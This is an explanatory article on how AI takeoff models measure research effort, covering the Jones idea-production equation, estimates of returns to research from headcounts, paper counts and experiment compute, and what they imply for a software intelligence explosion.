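# How AI takeoff models measure research effort: researcher headcount, experiment compute and automated labour

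## What research effort means in a model of AI progress

AI takeoff models are mathematical descriptions of how fast AI would improve once AI systems did much of the work of improving it. The core of most of these models comes from the economics of innovation, in which a stock of technology grows in response to the research that goes into it. Here the technology is software, defined broadly to include the training methods, model designs, data and code that turn computing power ("compute") into a capable system. The central question is whether better software could lead to still better software at a rising pace while the stock of hardware stays fixed, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. The answer depends on the growth of a single input, research effort (R), but modelers disagree about what it should include. Some count researchers, while others count compute for experiments,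 money or the work of AI systems.

### Software efficiency

The output of research in these models is software efficiency (A), which measures how little compute it takes to reach a given capability. If a capability took 100 units of training compute last year and takes 50 now, A has doubled. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define A this way in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They offer a simple yardstick, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. By that yardstick, A rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly two and a half times a year. In their calculations, they assume that A triples each year.

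Training efficiency and inference efficiency (how efficiently a trained model runs) can improve at different rates. On the same chips, a company can train a more capable model if training efficiency doubles, or run twice as many copies of its existing model if inference efficiency doubles. Most estimates of past AI progress concern training, so A means training efficiency unless stated otherwise.

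### The Jones equation

The standard link between effort and efficiency comes from the economist Charles Jones, who devised it for whole economies. Growth models from around 1990 implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this, and proposed a modified model. Applied to AI, its equation for new ideas is

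dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

The left side is the amount of efficiency gained per unit of time. (A constant multiplier belongs on the right, but a suitable choice of units makes it one.) Dividing both sides by A turns the amount into a growth rate, written g_A:

g_A = R^λ / A^β

The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. With effort held constant, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. If β is one, a team that was raising efficiency by 40 percent a year will raise it by only 20 percent a year once efficiency has doubled. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) describes β as the net result of two opposing effects (he writes the exponent on A as φ, which equals 1−β). Earlier discoveries make later researchers more productive, which is the "standing on shoulders" effect. But researchers find the obvious ideas first, so the rest are harder to find, just as each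 catch in a pond of 100 fish makes the next one harder (the "fishing-out" effect). If β is between zero and one, past discoveries help researchers on balance, but not enough to keep percentage growth steady without more effort. If β is above one, the fishing-out effect is stronger. The models that Jones criticised had in effect set β to zero.

The evidence for a positive β is strong in older industries. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* that doubling computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

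The other exponent, λ, describes how well research runs in parallel. Doubling effort multiplies the rate of discovery at that moment by 2^λ. Jones expects λ to be below one because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.7, twice as many researchers make about 1.6 times as much progress.

### Returns to research effort

Nobody observes β or λ directly. Their ratio is easier to get at, provided that growth has been steady, and it takes four steps. First take logarithms of the growth equation:

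ln g_A = λ ln R − β ln A

Then differentiate with respect to time. The logarithm of a quantity changes at that quantity's growth rate, so

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ g_R − β g_A

where g_R is the growth rate of effort. Under steady growth g_A does not change, the left side is zero, and λ g_R = β g_A. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

The ratio r, the returns to research effort, is the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) solves the equation over time and finds that A^β grows with all the research done so far, after a discount for duplication. When effort grows steadily, cumulative effort eventually doubles as often as yearly effort, so r is also the number of doublings of software efficiency per doubling of cumulative effort.

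Suppose that efficiency triples in a year, which is growth of 1.10 log points (the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor). If effort doubled over the same year, it grew by 0.69 log points, and r is 1.10/0.69, or 1.59. If effort instead quadrupled, it grew by 1.39 log points, and the same software progress gives an r of 0.79.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this division of growth rates the "naive" method and recommend it only for rough estimates. It is exact when effort and efficiency both grow exponentially. It still works tolerably when effort keeps rising and λ is large, but it can mislead when λ is small. One reason is that efficiency growth responds to effort with a delay. If companies suddenly start expanding effort twice as fast, g_R jumps at once while g_A climbs gradually, so the ratio understates r for a while. Cunningham and colleagues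 justify the method by the smoothness of past algorithmic progress, but they do not expect the condition to hold if AI begins to speed up its own development.

### The threshold of one

Now let AI systems do all of the research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article by a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, sets effort equal to efficiency multiplied by the stock of compute on which the AI researchers run. The stock is fixed, so twice the efficiency gives twice the research. In symbols R = kA, with k a constant, and the growth equation becomes

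g_A = (kA)^λ / A^β = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If r is above one, meaning λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If r is below one, the growth rate falls as A rises, and progress fades. If r is exactly one, the growth rate stays constant. Epoch AI calls acceleration "foom" and fading "fizzle", names it borrows from the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

The two values of r from the example lead to very different paths. For simplicity, assume that λ is one, and that efficiency is tripling yearly when AI takes over the research. With r at 1.59, each doubling of efficiency takes about 77 percent as long as the one before, so efficiency in the equation reaches infinity after roughly two and a half years. With r at 0.79, each doubling takes about 20 percent longer than the last. After ten years, efficiency has risen about 180-fold, compared with 59,000-fold under steady tripling,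 and is still growing by about a third each year.

No real technology reaches infinity. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that some research problems have to be solved in sequence and that physical limits must eventually push r below one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that growth towards a vertical asymptote requires the time for one trip around the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching an asymptote. An r above one is therefore better evidence that progress will accelerate than that it will reach any particular speed.

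The threshold also depends on the assumption that effort rises one for one with efficiency. If effort rises only as A^η, the same substitution gives acceleration when η × r exceeds one, so at η = 0.5, r would have to exceed two. Cunningham and colleagues split η into how much capability a gain in efficiency brings and how much research effort a gain in capability brings. They consider the second the hardest part of the calculation to measure.

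### Why the growth of measured effort matters

Since r is a ratio of growth rates, it doesn't depend on the absolute size of R. If a survey finds 1,000 researchers one year and 2,000 the next, but misses half of them both times, the true numbers are 2,000 and 4,000. Both counts double, so the estimate of r is unaffected. But if the survey missed half the first year and nobody the second, it would find 1,000 and then 4,000. Measured effort would quadruple while true effort doubled, and the estimate of r would be 0.79 instead of 1.59. The more complete count alone would change the forecast from acceleration to fading.

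Errors of this second kind are easy to make because any count needs a boundary. Erdil and colleagues point out that, for progress in chess programs, one can equally well defend counting only the people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base. The same problem arises for language models, where company researchers draw on academic work. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, reason that staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. If so, adding the universities would lower the growth of measured effort and raise r. According to Chan and colleagues, leaving out neighbouring fields is harmless only if their labour grows at the same rate as the labour in the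 count.

The choice of effort measure rests largely on argument about what research needs, because measures are hard to test against data. Erdil and colleagues would ideally keep whichever measure best predicts observed progress, but they found this mostly unworkable. Often, none of the measures they tried predicted progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0). Bloom and colleagues had a related difficulty and left the falling price of light out of their cases. Its history is well documented, but they could not construct a research series covering generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs together.

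Absolute numbers do matter for the size of the initial jump when AI takes over research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report by the research organisation Forethought, argues that companies could soon afterwards run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. How much faster research would then go depends on how many human researchers each automated one is worth. A constant error in that ratio changes the initial speed of progress, but not whether progress then accelerates or fades.

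### Two jobs for one definition

A definition of research effort has to describe both past research, so that dividing g_A by g_R yields an estimate of r, and the inputs to research once AI does the work, so that the estimate can produce a forecast. A model may use a different measure for each. Ho and Whitfill explicitly do this. They calibrate r on counts of published papers and, separately, on staff and compute at OpenAI, while in their forecast effort rises with the number of simulated AI researchers. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* also states explicitly what it assumes about inputs after automation: cognitive labour (the research work of people and AI systems taken together) grows in proportion to the level of software, while compute for experiments stays constant.

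A model can use one measure of effort to estimate r and another to forecast, provided r still holds under the second measure. Bloom and colleagues measured effort in dollars, which buy equipment as well as labour. Chan and colleagues count only labour, because they ask what happens when compute is held fixed. They point out that r is then lower, because adding researchers alone achieves less than adding researchers and equipment together. An r estimated on all inputs is therefore too high for a forecast in which only labour grows. Counting only people in the historical data does not by itself solve this problem. Compute also grew quickly in those years, so simply dividing the rate of progress by headcount growth attributes the effect of extra compute to the researchers. How far labour can substitute for compute is a separate dispute.

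Efficiency also changes meaning between the past data and the assumption R = kA. The data mostly record training efficiency, whereas the assumption fits inference efficiency best, because when a system needs less compute to run, more copies can work at once. Chan and colleagues extend the assumption to training by supposing that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability gains, which they call "potentially questionable". Nobody knows how similar the returns are for the two kinds of efficiency. A model can therefore be wrong even if its estimate of r and its account of automated research are both sound, because the two may refer to different kinds of efficiency.

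### The candidate measures

The simplest measure is the number of human researchers (L), or a stand-in such as the number of people publishing in a field. Experiment compute (X), the computing power used to test ideas, suits the view that ideas are plentiful and the means of testing them are scarce. A combined measure averages the growth rates of people and compute, weighting each by its cost share (its fraction of research spending). Total research spending can also serve as a measure, once adjusted for changes in wages and the price of compute. The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, combines the rate at which a company completes experiments with research taste, the skill of choosing experiments worth running. Automated labour (N) is the work of AI systems, measured in human-researcher equivalents. Modellers estimate it by counting either the copies that the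 available inference compute can run or the research tasks that AI can take over.

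## Research effort as a count of researchers

Most published estimates of r measure effort by counting researchers, or by counting authors or papers as proxies. Central estimates for software range from about 0.8 to about 4, on both sides of the threshold of one. Some of that spread reflects real differences between fields, but much of it depends on who is counted.

### Chess engines and published authors

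This line of work began in 2024, when Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones equation to five areas of software and to the US economy. Their best data are on Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers estimate how much each update adds to its Elo rating, the standard scale of chess strength, and have also published how much Elo a faster computer adds. Combining these figures converts Elo gains into gains in software efficiency, at roughly one doubling per 100 points. The researchers measured effort by the number of tests completed per day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes, as a major Stockfish contributor had recommended.

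The 255 observations were enough to estimate the equation's two exponents separately. The estimates are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, so r is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold for acceleration is an r of one, which is little more than one standard error higher, so the data do not rule out acceleration.

Dividing the growth rates gives a very different answer. Efficiency grew by 0.55 log points a year and testing by 0.23, a ratio of 2.4. The two methods disagree because Stockfish was far from steady growth. With the fitted exponents, λg_R − βg_A = 0.39 × 0.23 − 0.48 × 0.55, or about −0.17, so the growth rate of efficiency should have been falling by about 17 percent a year. If testing kept growing at the same rate, efficiency growth would eventually settle at 0.19 log points a year.

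The chess result usually appears alongside headcount estimates, but it measures research effort by counting tests rather than people. Each test needs both a person with an idea and a computer to run it. If the number of tests per developer rose each year, then the number of developers grew more slowly than the number of tests, and r measured per developer would be higher than 0.83.

For the other four areas of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of efficiency growth over several years. In these areas they measured research effort by counting unique authors on relevant papers in OpenAlex, an open database of research publications. They defined each field by choosing from the concepts OpenAlex uses to label papers.

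| Field | What stands in for effort | Growth of the stand-in (log points per year) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Tests completed per day on Fishtest | 0.23 | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers labelled both "computer vision" and "deep learning" | 0.64 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning (Atari games) | Authors of papers on reinforcement learning | 0.46 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
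| SAT solvers (programs that test whether a logical formula can be true) | Authors of papers on Boolean satisfiability | 0.08 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
| Linear programming (a standard optimisation method) | Authors of papers on linear programming | 0.07 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |
| US economy | Investment in intellectual property divided by graduates' earnings | 0.05 | 0.25 (standard error 0.06) |

The ranges in brackets are 90 percent intervals. Each growth rate for the number of authors is the field's efficiency growth divided by the simple ratio that Erdil and colleagues report for it. The number of authors nearly doubled every year in deep-learning vision but took about a decade to double in linear programming. The last row, which uses data from Bloom and colleagues, is only loosely a headcount, because it is an amount of money divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of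 college.

One growth rate cannot determine two exponents, so for the author-based fields the researchers used Bayesian inference. They started from a deliberately vague prior, under which r had a median of one and a 90 percent range from about 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it on the single observed rate. This narrowed the ranges considerably, but the estimates of the individual exponents remain implausible. For example, the median λ for computer vision is 1.41, although duplicated work should keep it below one. At most, the ratio of the exponents is informative.

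Even the ratio is less certain than the table suggests, because the efficiency figures are rough. The vision estimate assumes that efficiency doubles every nine months, but according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the original measurement had a 95 percent interval from 4 to 25 months. Dividing the growth rates at those extremes by the growth in authors gives an r from 0.5 to 3.3. The figure for SAT solvers has an even weaker basis. Erdil and colleagues took a statement in one paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and combined it with the classic two-year doubling time for hardware.

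Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight than the other four because the chess data are the best, and treats it as weak evidence against a software explosion. This weighting is reasonable on grounds of data quality, but it relies most on the one software estimate that is not based on a count of researchers, and computer chess has little resemblance to training language models.

### Doubling times against the growth of a profession

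Forethought's March 2025 report on the automation of AI research, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collected a wider range of evidence on software progress. The training efficiency of image recognition doubled about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For translation systems the doubling time was four to six months, and for language models about eight. The cost of running a language model of fixed ability halved about every 3.6 months, although cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain some of that drop. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running efficiency.

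Eth and Davidson have much less evidence on the growth of effort. Their figures for r in vision, chess, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming come from Erdil and colleagues, so the two works do not independently confirm each other. They assemble only one headcount themselves, for algorithms in general. An earlier study of many families of algorithms found a median efficiency gain of 28 percent a year on problems with large datasets. No data series counts the people who produced those gains, so Eth and Davidson looked at the computing profession in the United States. Between 1970 and 2014, employment in programming grew about 12-fold, bachelor's degrees in computer science about 25-fold and master's degrees about 20-fold. They put the growth of all three at around 7 percent a year, and 28 divided by 7 gives an r of about 4.

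The estimate is more sensitive to the choice of series than the rounded figures suggest. In log points, programming jobs alone give an r of 4.4 and bachelor's degrees alone give 3.4. Neither series is close to a count of the relevant researchers, because most programmers don't invent algorithms and many of the people who invent them work outside the United States. Eth and Davidson call their assumptions questionable and advise taking the result with "an especially large grain of salt".

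They then raise their estimates of r to account for two kinds of progress that the efficiency data leave out. The first is techniques applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, which multiply the gains from better training algorithms. Suppose that training algorithms double efficiency in a year and these later techniques double it again. Efficiency then rises fourfold for the same growth in researchers, so r is twice as high. They raise r by up to a factor of two for these techniques, and plausibly by another factor of two for the second kind of progress, new capabilities that efficiency measures do not capture. Their best guess for r becomes 1 to 4. They halve this to 0.5 to 2 if hardware stops growing, because past researchers had ever more compute.

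Neither factor of two was measured, and together they could change r as much as switching between most of the fields in the table. The adjustment also assumes that the count already included the researchers who produced the extra gains. If a separate group developed fine-tuning and that group was growing faster, measured effort should rise too, and the adjustment to r would be smaller.

### Counting papers

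Forethought mentioned an unpublished analysis by Epoch AI suggesting that r for language models was at least as high as for vision. Later in 2025, Ho and Whitfill published an estimate using the Bayesian method of Erdil and colleagues, but they counted papers instead of unique authors. They reasoned that more productive researchers publish more, so counting papers weights researchers by productivity. For vision they kept the same pair of OpenAlex concepts. For language models they took papers labelled both "natural language processing" and "deep learning".

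*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists r as 1.89 for language models (interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (interval 0.73 to 2.09). Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for reinforcement learning also exceeds one. The language-model figure is the most favourable to an intelligence explosion, since even the lower end of its 90 percent credible interval is above one. However, the intervals for the three fields overlap heavily, so the data do not show that returns are higher for language models.

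The interval also reflects only the uncertainty within the model, which assumes that papers on language processing are the right measure of effort and that software progress ran at a constant rate. The two estimates of r for computer vision give some idea of how much the choice of measure matters. Counting authors gave 1.44 and counting papers gave 1.26. Counting papers would give a lower estimate if authors became more prolific, because the number of papers would then grow faster than the number of authors. The difference is small compared with the intervals, but both counts come from the same database and cover the same published work. A count with a different scope could change r much more.

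### Staff at AI companies

Much of the work on leading language models never becomes a paper, so the alternative is to count the staff of the companies that build them. The main public source is Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of revenue, funding, staff and compute spending at leading developers. Epoch AI aims to count full-time, permanent employees and takes its figures from company statements and press reports. It lists only 51 staff counts for 11 companies, or fewer than five per company on average. One of these counts is 52 employees at OpenAI in 2016.

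Staff numbers at OpenAI and Anthropic have grown by a factor of roughly two to three a year since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that in 2023 Anthropic went from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, an online analysis, uses Epoch AI's data to put annual staff growth at a factor of 1.7 for OpenAI and 3 for Anthropic. Using figures from market-research firms, which often report more employees than the press does, it puts annual growth at a factor of 2 for OpenAI, 2.4 for Anthropic and only 1.4 for Google DeepMind.

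The newest headcount estimate of r uses these company data. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Karthik Tadepalli averages two figures for staff growth to get 0.86 log points a year. One is Ho and Whitfill's 0.85 log points a year at OpenAI. The other is about 140 percent a year across AI companies, which comes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) and ultimately from Epoch AI's data. For efficiency, Tadepalli uses a growth rate of 0.92, based half on the falling cost of running open models at a fixed level of performance and half on three estimates of training efficiency. The resulting r is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

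An estimate this close to one can fall on either side of it depending on which company's headcount is used. With the same efficiency growth, Epoch AI's figures would give an r of 0.84 for Anthropic and 1.73 for OpenAI. DeepMind's slower headcount growth would give 2.7. Software ideas circulate among these companies, so none of the three ratios can be right for the whole industry.

The efficiency and staff figures also cover different periods. Three of the four efficiency estimates in Tadepalli's average cover roughly the decade from 2012, whereas the staff figures begin in late 2022. Hiring was much slower before then. OpenAI grew from 52 people in 2016 to 375 in early 2023, or about 0.32 log points a year. If the older efficiency gains came from that slower expansion, dividing them by the growth rate of the later hiring boom makes r too low. Efficiency data from the boom would not fully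 solve the problem, because efficiency growth lags behind effort.

Not all staff are researchers, either. Epoch AI's count for OpenAI includes support staff, while its count for Google covers the main AI division, which excludes many equivalent jobs. If support staff were a constant share of the total, headcount would still track growth in the number of researchers, but the mix seems to be changing. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that research made up only 12 percent of open positions at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI in March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had risen from 17 to 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI.

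Openings show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it employs, so these percentages cannot correct the headcount directly, but they do suggest the direction of the error. Suppose total staff grow 2.3-fold in a year while researchers fall from 40 to 30 percent of the total. The number of researchers then grows only 1.7-fold, or 0.55 log points instead of 0.83. With efficiency growth of 0.92, r rises from 1.1 to 1.7. Research is also hard to separate from other work, because an engineer who keeps a training cluster running may contribute as much to software progress as someone with "research" in their job title. Davidson and colleagues use a figure of 110 percent a year for software researchers, but they get it by fitting their model, not by measurement.

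### Why count people at all

Headcounts have the practical advantage of long records. The US series runs from 1948, the programming figures from 1970 and the author counts for SAT solvers from 1997. Spending figures also go back a long way, but Erdil and colleagues point out that, even after adjusting for wages, a large increase in spending may buy less research than it seems to, because the additional researchers are not as good as the average one. Patent counts can change because intellectual property law has changed.

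The stronger argument for counting researchers is that AI would replace researchers. The forecast concerns what happens when the supply of research labour expands very quickly, and a historical estimate per researcher also concerns research labour. If one automated researcher does the work of one human, r carries over without any conversion from dollars or experiments. This is a good reason to want an estimate for labour, but a simple headcount may not provide one, because compute grew over the same years.

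Headcount, like other measures of research effort, seldom predicts progress well. For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that researchers have no effect (p = 0.13). One reason is that the number of researchers and productivity both rose so smoothly that their correlation was 0.97. The 66 annual observations therefore contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones would. For the four fields with author counts, the data provide only a single growth rate, so the effect can't be tested. Only chess shows a significant effect (p = 0.004), and effort there is measured by the number of tests rather than researchers. These results don't show that researchers don't matter, but the case for using headcount has to rest mainly on prior plausibility.

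Progress may also affect research effort. People move into fields that look promising, and AI companies hired rapidly after ChatGPT's success. Erdil and colleagues raise this problem for chess and say it could bias the estimated effect of effort either up or down. The usual remedy is to find something that changes effort without otherwise affecting progress, but they could not find a convincing candidate.

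### Unpublished work and uneven skill

Ho and Whitfill note that much AI research consists of training models, which a count of papers does not capture directly. Someone who spends a year improving a company's training methods without publishing adds nothing to the count. If a growing share of research goes unpublished, the count understates the growth of research effort, and the estimate of r is too high.

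Differences in skill between researchers don't bias the estimate of r if average skill stays the same, but they do if the average changes as the field grows. Forethought estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do AI software research of some kind, and that very few of them work on the most advanced systems. If rapid hiring brings in less able or less experienced people, effective effort grows more slowly than headcount, and the true r is higher than the estimate. For example, if average skill fell by 10 percent a year, Tadepalli's effort growth would drop from 0.86 to about 0.75 log points, and r would rise from 1.07 to 1.22. But a field that becomes famous and well paid can also attract better people than before, in which case the true r is lower than the estimate. No available data series is enough to tell which has happened in AI. It is harder still to tell whether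 enough weak researchers can equal one strong one, a question that matters most when counting AI workers.

### Ideas from outside the count

The most serious objection to these headcounts is that, however the modeller defines a field, some of its ideas come from researchers outside it. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a neural network. These connections are a standard part of language models but were largely inspired by work in computer vision, so a count of papers on language leaves out some of the research behind them. Similarly, the chess engine Stockfish made its largest jump in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, but Fishtest's records do not include the wider research on neural networks that made this possible.

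University researchers are the main group missing from counts of company staff, and including them would probably raise r. Ho and Whitfill infer that academic research has grown more slowly than company research, because companies own a rising share of large computing clusters and the academic share of notable AI models has fallen. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow at only about 23 percent a year, or 0.21 log points. Dividing the same efficiency growth of 0.92 by 0.21 gives an r of 4.4 instead of 1.07. Tadepalli's calculation allows effort growth to vary only between 0.64 and 1.15 log points, which excludes the sector-wide figure. Its finding that effort growth accounts for only 11 percent of the uncertainty about an explosion therefore depends on using a narrow count.

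A count of the whole sector has the opposite fault, because it treats every researcher as equally relevant. Ho and Whitfill mention that outsiders' ideas may not work at the scale of the largest models, which is a reason to give outsiders less weight. This fits a study cited by Tadepalli, which retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Nearly all of the gain came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, and the rest gave a gain of only about 2.6-fold. Researchers without large computers would struggle to tell which ideas depend on scale in this way. The argument is weaker for ideas borrowed from other fields, since a company's vision researchers may have as much compute as its language researchers.

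The disagreement is about how much weight to give outside research. Nobody has measured what share of effective effort it contributes. Suppose outside effort grows by 0.2 log points a year and company effort by 0.86. If outsiders contribute a tenth of effective effort, total effort grows by about 0.79 and r is 1.16, but if they contribute half, total effort grows by 0.53 and r is 1.74.

A higher r does not always make an explosion more likely, because the effect depends on whether AI also takes over the outsiders' work. Suppose half of effective effort comes from outside and stops growing while companies automate their own research. Total effort then rises only with the square root of software efficiency (η = 0.5, as in the previous section), so η × r is 0.5 × 1.74 = 0.87, which is below the threshold. The narrow count gave 1.07, so allowing for outside ideas changes the forecast from slight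 acceleration to fading. If automated researchers could also do the work of universities and neighbouring fields, η would be 1 and the full 1.74 would apply.

Davidson and colleagues model this kind of dependence by treating the economy as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, growth reaches a singularity within six years if AI automates all software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere. The model includes a second feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research, so the simulation does not test software progress on fixed hardware.

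## Research effort as compute spent on experiments

Headcounts leave out the computers on which researchers test their ideas, and at OpenAI computing power has grown faster than staff. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. The paper forecasts AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Compute also grew exponentially in those years, so slower growth in compute might slow the growth of time horizons too.

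### The compute-only equations

The model has two equations. Write Y for the time horizon, T for the compute in a final training run and X for experiment compute:

Y = F(A × T)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

The upper equation multiplies training compute by efficiency, and some smooth function F maps the product to a time horizon. The lower equation is the Jones equation with X in place of R.

The forecast comes from rewriting both as growth rates. Let ε be the percentage rise in the time horizon when A × T rises by one percent. Then

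g_Y = ε × (g_T + g_A)

Once experiment compute has grown steadily for a while, g_A settles at r × g_X, where r now measures the returns to compute. Whitfill and colleagues expect A to adjust within months because compute grows so fast. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a company's research and development (R&D) compute, both grow at the rate of the total, g_C, and

g_Y = ε × (1 + r) × g_C

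Since g_Y and g_C were both roughly constant from 2019 to 2025, ε must have been too. If ε stays constant, the growth rate of time horizons will be proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would lengthen the doubling time of time horizons from seven months to fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether ε is constant on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within a family use nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute, so if ε is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope of about 0.45 for both families accounted for 91 percent of the variation across 30 data points, and for 95 percent after a correction for how well each model balanced size against training data. The lines flatten somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers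 don't consider the result decisive. The check also concerns only the function F and provides no evidence that experiment compute is the right input to algorithmic progress.

### Why the model cannot produce a software explosion

Whitfill and colleagues say they leave out labour because compute may be the main bottleneck in AI research and because the assumption keeps the link between compute and time horizons simple. They acknowledge that it also rules out a software intelligence explosion.

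The exclusion follows directly from the lower equation. An explosion requires η × r above one, where effort rises as A^η. If hardware stays fixed and effort is experiment compute, effort does not rise at all. So η is zero, and the product is zero whatever the value of r. A million automated researchers would change nothing, because they do not appear in the equation. (Better software could also make each experiment cheaper, but the model leaves that out.)

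The study's figures illustrate how little r matters when compute is the input. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew by 1.27 log points a year, or about 3.5-fold, with a 95 percent interval from 0.67 to 3.61. OpenAI's R&D compute grew about as fast as the time horizon, at roughly 1.19 log points a year. Dividing efficiency growth by compute growth gives an r of about 1.1. That value would mean acceleration if the input were fully automated labour, but with compute as the input, progress fades as soon as compute stops growing. If λ and β are both one and efficiency is tripling yearly at the start, ten years of fixed compute raise it only 12-fold.

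Whitfill and colleagues claim only that the model is accurate while compute is the bottleneck, or until an explosion begins, so it can't count as evidence against an explosion.

### What happens if compute growth slows

The forecast takes future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI systems then complete month-long tasks half of the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than on the simple trend. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the path to them falls in the slow period. The delays also lengthen if ε declines as compute grows, which the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data might suggest. In that case, week-long tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

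Growth in frontier labs' compute will probably slow somewhat if hardware production does not accelerate. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20 percent and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would use about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than the world total. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

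The 2029 baseline may already be too late. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations from more recent trends, in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations concern a different set of tasks, but they suggest that progress can be faster than the 2025 trend line.

### Adding human researchers

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues replace experiment compute with a weighted combination of compute and human researchers:

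R = X^(1−α) × L^α

One calculation uses Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI to set α, the weight on labour, to 0.67 and r to 0.95, and assumes that staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Under these assumptions, halving compute growth lowers the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. If hiring slows along with compute, as it might when both depend on the same investors, the reduction returns to 50 percent.

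This correction is minor mainly because compute also raises time horizons directly, through larger training runs. The effect on software efficiency is much larger. With compute growing at 1.19 log points a year and staff at 0.47, the weighted growth of effort is 0.33 × 1.19 + 0.67 × 0.47, or 0.71. Halving compute growth reduces that to 0.51, a fall of 28 percent, whereas the compute-only model would have predicted 50 percent. Forecasts of software progress therefore need a better measure of research effort than forecasts of time horizons do.

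The appendix's model also leaves open the possibility of an explosion, although the appendix considers only human labour. If AI systems took over all of the labour and their number grew with A, η would equal α. Then η × r would be 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.64, and progress would still fade. But this result would depend on the estimates, so better data could overturn it, whereas the main model assumes that progress fades.

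### How much compute goes to experiments

The main evidence that experiments matter is how much companies spend on them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running models for users. Only about a tenth of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. The largest of these was GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI assumes occupied between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three to five and a half months. The spending totals come from documents OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI also guessed that OpenAI spread its research compute costs over two years.

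Two Chinese developers published comparable figures when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compare them with OpenAI:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

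Each company's figure is very uncertain. For instance, the share MiniMax spent on final runs falls to about 12 percent without its video models, although that calculation subtracts the models' final training from the spending on final runs but leaves their research costs in the total. Still, three companies of very different sizes all spent most of their R&D compute on something other than final runs.

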